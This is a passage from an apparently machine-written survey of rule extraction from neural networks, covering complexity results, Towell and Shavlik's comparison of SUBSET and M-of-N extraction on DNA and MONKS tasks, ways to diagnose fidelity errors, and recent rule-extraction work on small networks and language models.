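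For a single unit, a program can do the first task, finding a minimal reason, by adding up weights. For a network, the task is at least as hard as deciding whether the network is ever on. Suppose the network is off for some input. If it is off for every input, the minimal reason for that answer contains no conditions, and otherwise it contains at least one, so finding the reason also settles whether the network is ever on.

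Extracting rules does not remove the difficulty, because Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine tasks are also NP-hard for formulas in disjunctive normal form, the form of an extracted rule list. For example, in the network built from a 3SAT formula, the output is off if any hidden unit is off, and each hidden unit is off only when all the conditions in its clause fail. So $L$ short rules describe exactly when the network is off, but deciding whether any input matches none of them requires solving the original formula.

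Audemard and colleagues require a task to be tractable for both answers. Given a list of rules for "off", finding an input that gives "off" is easy, since any rule without a contradiction supplies one, but finding an input that gives "on" is hard.

Checking rules after extraction can be just as hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers how to check whether the rules are true of a given network, whether they are consistent (some network could obey them all), and whether they are exhaustive (they leave at most one possible output for every input).

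Checking whether a rule always holds for the network is co-NP-complete both for networks of ReLU units and for Boolean networks, which use step functions and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no fast method is known for confirming that none exists. Wurm's proof for ordinary rules about Boolean networks puts the hard formula into the rule's if-part, so it does not show that short conjunctive rules are hard to check. Liu and colleagues' theorem does show this for threshold networks in general, because "the output is always off" is a rule with no conditions, and confirming it means showing that the network is never on.

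Wurm proves that checking consistency and exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard for rules whose if-parts can be arbitrary Boolean combinations of conditions. Consistency is easier to check for lists of conjunctions with a yes-or-no conclusion, because a program only has to compare each confirming rule with each disconfirming one. Two such rules contradict each other if no input must be true in one and false in the other, since some pattern then satisfies both. Exhaustiveness stays hard to check even for these lists. In the 3SAT network, for example, it is hard to determine whether the "off" rules cover every input pattern.

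Consistency and exhaustiveness are trivial to check for monotonicity rules, such as "raising this input never lowers the output". A network that always gives the same output obeys every such rule, so these rules are always consistent and never exhaustive. Checking whether a particular network obeys them is still co-NP-complete.

Wurm also proves that no finite, consistent list of ordinary rules can completely determine the output of a ReLU network with continuous inputs, unless that output is constant. Somewhere the output must vary within a region where the same rules apply, and a slightly different network can rearrange the values there without violating any rule. This limit does not apply to threshold networks with true-or-false inputs, because they have finitely many input patterns and a long enough list can specify the output for each one.

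## Testing the extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity and size

Extracted rules should be accurate, faithful to the network, and short enough to read. Accuracy is how often the rules classify new cases correctly. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network, whether the network is right or wrong. Towell and Shavlik admitted that readability is hard to define, and judged it by the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, and whether individual rules made sense.

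Rules can do well on one measure and badly on another. Rules that copy a poor network perfectly have high fidelity but low accuracy. If a network and a set of rules each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but are never wrong on the same question, they agree on only 80% of the questions, so the rules' fidelity is lower than their accuracy. The complete list of rules for the unit that needs 11 of its 20 inputs has perfect fidelity, but with 167,960 rules it is too long to read.

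Accuracy and fidelity limit each other. If a network is right in 90% of cases and the rules agree with it in 95%, the rules' accuracy must lie between 85% and 95%, because they differ from the network in only 5% of cases.

High fidelity can mean little when one answer is rare. In the network with two hidden units whose rules were combined by substitution above, the output is on for only two of the 32 input patterns, 11010 and 11100, when the hidden units send on their actual sigmoid outputs. The extracted rules also give "on" for 11000, so their fidelity is 31 out of 32, or 97%. An empty list of rules, which always gives "off", still scores 94%. It helps to count omissions, where the network is on but no rule applies, separately from false firings, where a rule applies but the network is off. The extracted rules have one false firing and no omissions, while the empty list has two omissions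 and no false firings.

### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik compared SUBSET with their own M-of-N method on two DNA problems. The first was to tell 53 promoters from 53 other sequences, using the network with 228 inputs. The second was to find splice junctions, the points where higher organisms cut out superfluous stretches of DNA when making a protein. Each example had 60 bases, and the task was to classify the middle as the start of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither. They had 3,190 examples but used a random 1,000 to save computing time.

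KBANN built both networks from existing rules that were poor classifiers by themselves. The promoter rules recognised no promoters, so they were right for exactly half the sequences. The 21 splice-junction rules were right for 61% of the examples, mainly because they usually classified examples as "neither", which was correct for about half the examples.

Towell and Shavlik tested the trained networks and their rules with tenfold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. They ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

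M-of-N extraction treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so only the number of them that are true matters. For each unit, the program groups connections with similar weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other, then gives each connection its group's average weight. It deletes groups that can't change the unit's output or that aren't needed for any training example. To compensate for these changes, it makes the sigmoid steeper and retrains the biases, keeping the weights fixed. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and simplifies the rule where possible. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit with a bias of 10.9 has three connections with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. Two heavy connections total 12.2, which exceeds the bias, but one heavy connection and all four light ones total only 10.5. The light connections therefore make no difference,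 and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

On new promoter sequences, SUBSET's rules were about as accurate as those of three programs that learn or revise rules without a neural network. The M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than all of these, and not significantly less accurate than the networks. On splice junctions, SUBSET's rules were much less accurate than every other method in the comparison. In an earlier version of the study by Towell and Shavlik, which used eleven repetitions instead of ten, SUBSET's rules were also significantly less accurate than the networks on both problems.

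SUBSET's promoter rules did only slightly better on the training sequences than on new ones. The rules failed to reproduce the network's outputs even on the sequences it was trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain their errors.

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples:

| Agreement with the network | SUBSET | M-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, overall | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, when the network is right | 90% | 98% |
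| Promoters, when the network is wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, overall | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, when the network is right | 87% | 95% |
| Splice junctions, when the network is wrong | 38% | 31% |

These figures contain two inconsistencies. The article's text gives SUBSET's overall fidelity on splice junctions as 87%, not 86%. More importantly, M-of-N's overall fidelity on promoters can't be 99% if the two figures below it are correct, because the overall rate is an average of those two and cannot exceed 98%. M-of-N still agrees with the network more often than SUBSET on both problems, but its lead on promoters may be smaller than the table shows.

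The table also shows that neither method reproduces the networks' mistakes well. When a promoter network misclassified a training sequence, SUBSET's rules gave the same wrong answer only 24% of the time. This is an advantage if the rules will replace the network, but it makes them a poor guide to why the network made those mistakes. High overall agreement on the training examples can hide this weakness, because the networks misclassified few of them.

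### How readable the rules were

SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The rules are short, averaging about 4.9 conditions for promoters and 2.9 for splice junctions. M-of-N produced fewer rules than the rule sets the networks had started from, with roughly the same total number of conditions.

The counts make M-of-N's rules look somewhat simpler than they are, because Towell and Shavlik counted them before the final simplification, which can split one rule into several and repeat conditions. Many of the rules also contain weights. One rule for the promoter's minus35 region counts the matches with three patterns of bases, multiplies the counts by 4.0, 1.5 and −1.5, and requires a total of more than 10. A reader has to do arithmetic to apply this rule, much as they would for the original unit. Towell and Shavlik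 called these rules "somewhat murky" and thought SUBSET's individual rules were often easier to understand, although its full lists of rules were harder.

Towell and Shavlik lowered SUBSET's limits to get a list short enough to print, and extracted the 36 promoter rules described earlier. A note below the list gives the rules' accuracy on the test set as 75%, but according to the text, they have an error rate of about 25% on the training set. This network had been trained on all the examples, so the 75% is probably accuracy on training sequences, where guessing would be right half the time.

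The short list also illustrates why SUBSET needs so many rules. Towell and Shavlik noticed that its twelve rules for the minus10 region approximate a single condition of the form "at least 3 of 7". It takes 35 rules to write out such a condition in full as conjunctions.

### The MONKS problems

The correct rules for real DNA data are not known, so Towell and Shavlik also used two artificial tasks, the MONKS problems. The tasks concern imaginary figures with six features: head shape, body shape, whether they smile, what they hold, jacket colour and whether they wear a tie. These features have 432 possible combinations, few enough to test every one.

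In the first problem, a figure is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. Four short conjunctions express this. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six statements about it are true, such as "the head is round" and "the jacket is red". This takes 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, or one rule that requires at least two of the statements to be true but not three or more.

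Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules in ways such as deleting, adding or swapping conditions. They built a network from the damaged rules, trained it on a small sample of figures, and extracted rules with both methods. They repeated this with larger and larger samples until the network and both sets of rules classified all 432 figures correctly. For each kind of damage, they ran the experiment 25 times and compared how many training examples the network and each method needed.

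The results cover five kinds of damage to the first problem and eight to the second. Seven other kinds of damage to the second problem left the network unable to learn even its training examples. In 12 of the 13 cases, the M-of-N rules were fully correct after fewer examples than the network needed. SUBSET usually needed more examples than either, though it needed fewer than the network in several cases and fewer than M-of-N in one.

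In one version of the first problem, SUBSET never found correct rules, even though the network reliably learned the task from half of the figures. This is surprising because the correct answer is a list of four short conjunctions, which is the form SUBSET produces. In one case where SUBSET failed, M-of-N's rules contained several useless conditions.

Towell and Shavlik blame small weights that reflect chance patterns in the training sample. These weights can add up to a wrong answer on other examples, even when the network classifies its training examples perfectly. M-of-N removes many of them, but SUBSET is meant to reproduce their effects. By this explanation, a faithful extraction can be less accurate than an unfaithful one. It would also explain why M-of-N's rules were sometimes more accurate than the promoter networks in earlier tests, an advantage that disappeared once Towell and Shavlik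 trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting.

### How much the comparison says about subset search

Towell and Shavlik limited SUBSET, which they called a "straw man", to about 300 rules per problem, so their experiments tested a search that stopped early. The first 300 rules can cover only a tiny fraction of the patterns that switch a unit on, as with the unit that needs 11 of its 20 inputs. Fu reported almost perfect agreement for KT on wind shear, but gave few details.

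The choice of problems also helped M-of-N. Whether a DNA sequence works as a promoter may depend on whether enough bonds form between the DNA and a protein at several possible sites, and M-of-N rules express this kind of counting naturally. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged this. They expected subset algorithms to match M-of-N's accuracy on problems whose solutions are naturally written as sets of conjunctions, but not to exceed it on the two DNA problems.

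However, the form of the rules cannot by itself explain the difference in accuracy. Towell and Shavlik pointed out that any M-of-N rule can be rewritten as an equivalent list of conjunctions. For example, the seven-input unit's rule, "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs", becomes three rules with two conditions each. A complete subset search on the simplified network would therefore produce a longer list of rules with the same accuracy and fidelity as M-of-N's.

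M-of-N uses the training examples to decide which weights to delete, then retrains the biases, while SUBSET works from the original weights alone. Some of M-of-N's advantage may come from this second round of fitting. KT similarly retrains the network after removing small weights, but Towell and Shavlik did not add this step to SUBSET in their comparison. A fairer test would have run the SUBSET and M-of-N searches on the same pruned and retrained network.

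With 106 promoter sequences, a single error changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point. All the networks in the comparison started from rules, so the experiments don't show which method would do better on a network that starts from random weights. Towell and Shavlik say that M-of-N extraction requires networks that start from rules.

The difference in length is more certain, since even a perfect search can't shorten the list of conjunctions for a unit that counts equally weighted inputs.

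### Finding the source of an error

Extracted rules can disagree with the network for two reasons, and a single fidelity figure doesn't separate them. The search may have missed a rule, or the assumption that every unit is fully on or fully off may have changed the network's answer. M-of-N makes the same assumption and its rules still agree closely with the network, which suggests that the assumption did limited harm in these networks. But M-of-N also steepens the sigmoid and retrains the biases, which reduces that harm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SUBSET's error came from each cause.

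One can separate the causes by adding an intermediate comparison, in which a version of the network rounds every hidden unit's output to 0 or 1:

1. Check each rule against its own unit by adding weights, as in the worst-case test. A rule that fails can cause false firings.
2. Compare each unit's list of rules with the unit treated as on or off, and count the "on" patterns that no rule covers. These are the omissions caused by limits on the search.
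3. Compare the rounded network with the original one. Any difference comes from the on-or-off assumption, because this step involves no extracted rules.
4. Compare the combined rules with the original network, first on held-out cases and then on all possible inputs or a random sample of them. Count omissions and false firings separately.
5. Compare the rules and the original network with the correct answers on the held-out cases, to measure accuracy.

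For example, suppose again that the search has missed the rule "$x_3$ and $x_5$" for $h_2$ in the network with two hidden units, so the program wrongly treats $h_2$ as off for the input 11101.

| Input pattern | Extracted rules | Rounded network | Original network | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11010 and 11100 | on | on | on | no error |
| 11000 | on | on | off | on-or-off assumption |
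| 11101 | on | off | off | missing rule for $h_2$ |
| the other 28 | off | off | off | no error |

The rules now agree with the original network on 30 of the 32 patterns, the same score as an empty list of rules. A more thorough search would correct the answer for 11101 but not for 11000. In larger networks, the two kinds of error can cancel out, so the final comparison may show fewer errors than the intermediate comparisons.

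Held-out cases indicate how the rules will perform in ordinary use, while random inputs from the whole range of possibilities show how they behave in unfamiliar situations. The MONKS tests could cover all 432 possible inputs, but there are about $2 \times 10^{34}$ possible DNA sequences with 57 bases. Tests on problems of this size have to use a sample, because proving that a rule always holds for a network is hard in general, as Wurm found.

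If the rules and the network agree on every input in a random sample of $m$, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about $3/m$, or roughly 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. But if the network is on for only one input in a million, a sample of that size will probably contain no such input, and an empty list of rules would pass. It therefore helps to also test inputs chosen to satisfy each rule, which can reveal false firings, and inputs known to turn the network on, which can reveal omissions.

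### Recent work on small networks

In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) use a method close to the original subset search. They search for combinations of a unit's conditions and delete subsumed rules. They call this disentanglement and do not cite Fu or Towell and Shavlik. Their networks have a layer of units that learn to act as conjunctions, followed by a layer of units that join them with "or". Earlier methods for these networks dropped each conjunctive unit's small weights and turned the rest into a single rule.

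One unit in their paper has weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, and its inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The network sets the unit's bias from its weights so that the unit is on whenever the absolute weights of the failed conditions add up to less than 3, half the largest absolute weight. The unit therefore stays on if one of the three inputs with a weight of 2 or −2 has the wrong value, but not if two do. The best single rule requires all five conditions, so it misses the cases in which one of these inputs is wrong. The exact description has three rules with four conditions each, and each rule leaves out a different one of these three inputs.

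The program looks for conditions it can leave out, starting with single conditions and then trying larger sets. When it can't add another condition to a set without exceeding the limit, the conditions outside the set form a minimal rule. Any condition with at least half the largest weight must appear in every rule, so the search can ignore it.

Baugh and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false firings into a number between 0 and 1. The new translation lowered the network's score less than the old one did on every dataset except one about forest cover. On mushrooms, the old translation lowered the score by 0.316 and the new one by only 0.029, to 0.971. The new translation also produced fewer than four rules per network on average. On a MONKS problem, it produced four rules with about two conditions each, which fits the first MONKS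 problem, and scored 0.992 against the network's 1.000.

The running time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses, and Baugh and colleagues set a limit of 180 seconds. They suggest removing more connections to keep the search manageable. They also apply the search only to the first layer, because the second layer's inputs may lie between −1 and +1. In one of their examples, a second-layer unit outputs 0.17, which counts as on, but rounding its inputs changes the output to −0.70, which counts as off. Using the search on the second layer gave worse results than the old method.

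*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes another exhaustive search on single units, using a logic in which statements can be partly true. The search tries every permitted way to split a unit with many inputs into a tree of two-input units. If the unit has no exact formula, the program keeps the tree whose outputs are closest to the unit's. It measures closeness as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the average difference between the outputs. A score of 1 means the outputs are identical on the tested inputs, and an average difference of 0.05 gives a score of about 0.95.

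Other recent methods obtain rules about hidden units differently. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) uses the rule-learning program C5.0 to connect one layer to the next. The tool in *Prophecy* (2025) writes rules that test whether particular neurons are on or off, and can keep only the rules that cover the most training cases. *BIRDNet* (2026) first finds implications in the data and builds a hidden unit for each. It then measures on held-out data how often an active unit goes with a particular class, and how much more often than chance.

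### Rules from language models

Subset search would be hard to apply to a large language model because a single internal value can depend on thousands of inputs and is rarely just on or off. Recent work on these models uses other methods to extract rules.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, studied models with up to 7 billion parameters. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers a feed-forward layer outputs. To find the neurons that matter for a task such as arithmetic, they replace a neuron's value with a baseline, such as its average, and check whether the model's answer changes. They test neurons in groups first and discard groups with too little effect. In comparisons with testing every neuron separately, this method found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of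 the work.

For each influential neuron, a program then learns a rule that predicts when the replacement changes the answer. The rules can use conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Across six combinations of model and task, Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential neurons, but only 399 (23%) had a rule that predicted the changes well on held-out cases. They required a correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. These rules describe when a neuron affects the model's answer, whereas SUBSET's rules guarantee that the neuron is on.

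*J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules for the decisions of language models trained as classifiers, for example to detect toxic comments. Its Boolean rules have at most five conditions per class, chosen from 16 variables. When all 16 variables came from a single layer of the model, the rules agreed with the classifier on 83% to 89% of held-out cases in three tasks.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) read rules from the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They first train sparse autoencoders, which describe the model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They then look for pairs of earlier features that activate a later one. For example, one feature activates at "then" if "If" appeared earlier in the text. There are too many possible pairs to examine, so the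 program takes the 100 most promising features for the first position and the 100 best partners for each. It ranks these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated influence on the later feature, and joins the best ones with "or".

About 100 such rules described most features well, but they worked less well in later layers. Ranking by influence found more of the active cases with fewer rules than ranking by weights, but caused more false firings. Some features also need a "not" condition. For example, one is active at the end of web addresses unless the address contains "twitter", an exception that a list of positive patterns would miss. The method ranks pairs separately and doesn't check the worst case, so it can't guarantee that a matching pair activates the feature whatever else is in the text.

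The test was also fairly easy because it left out weak activations, which are the hardest cases for a rule that treats a feature as either on or off. Friedman and colleagues took the 100 pieces of text that activated each feature most strongly and 100 that did not activate it at all, and used half of each group for evaluation.
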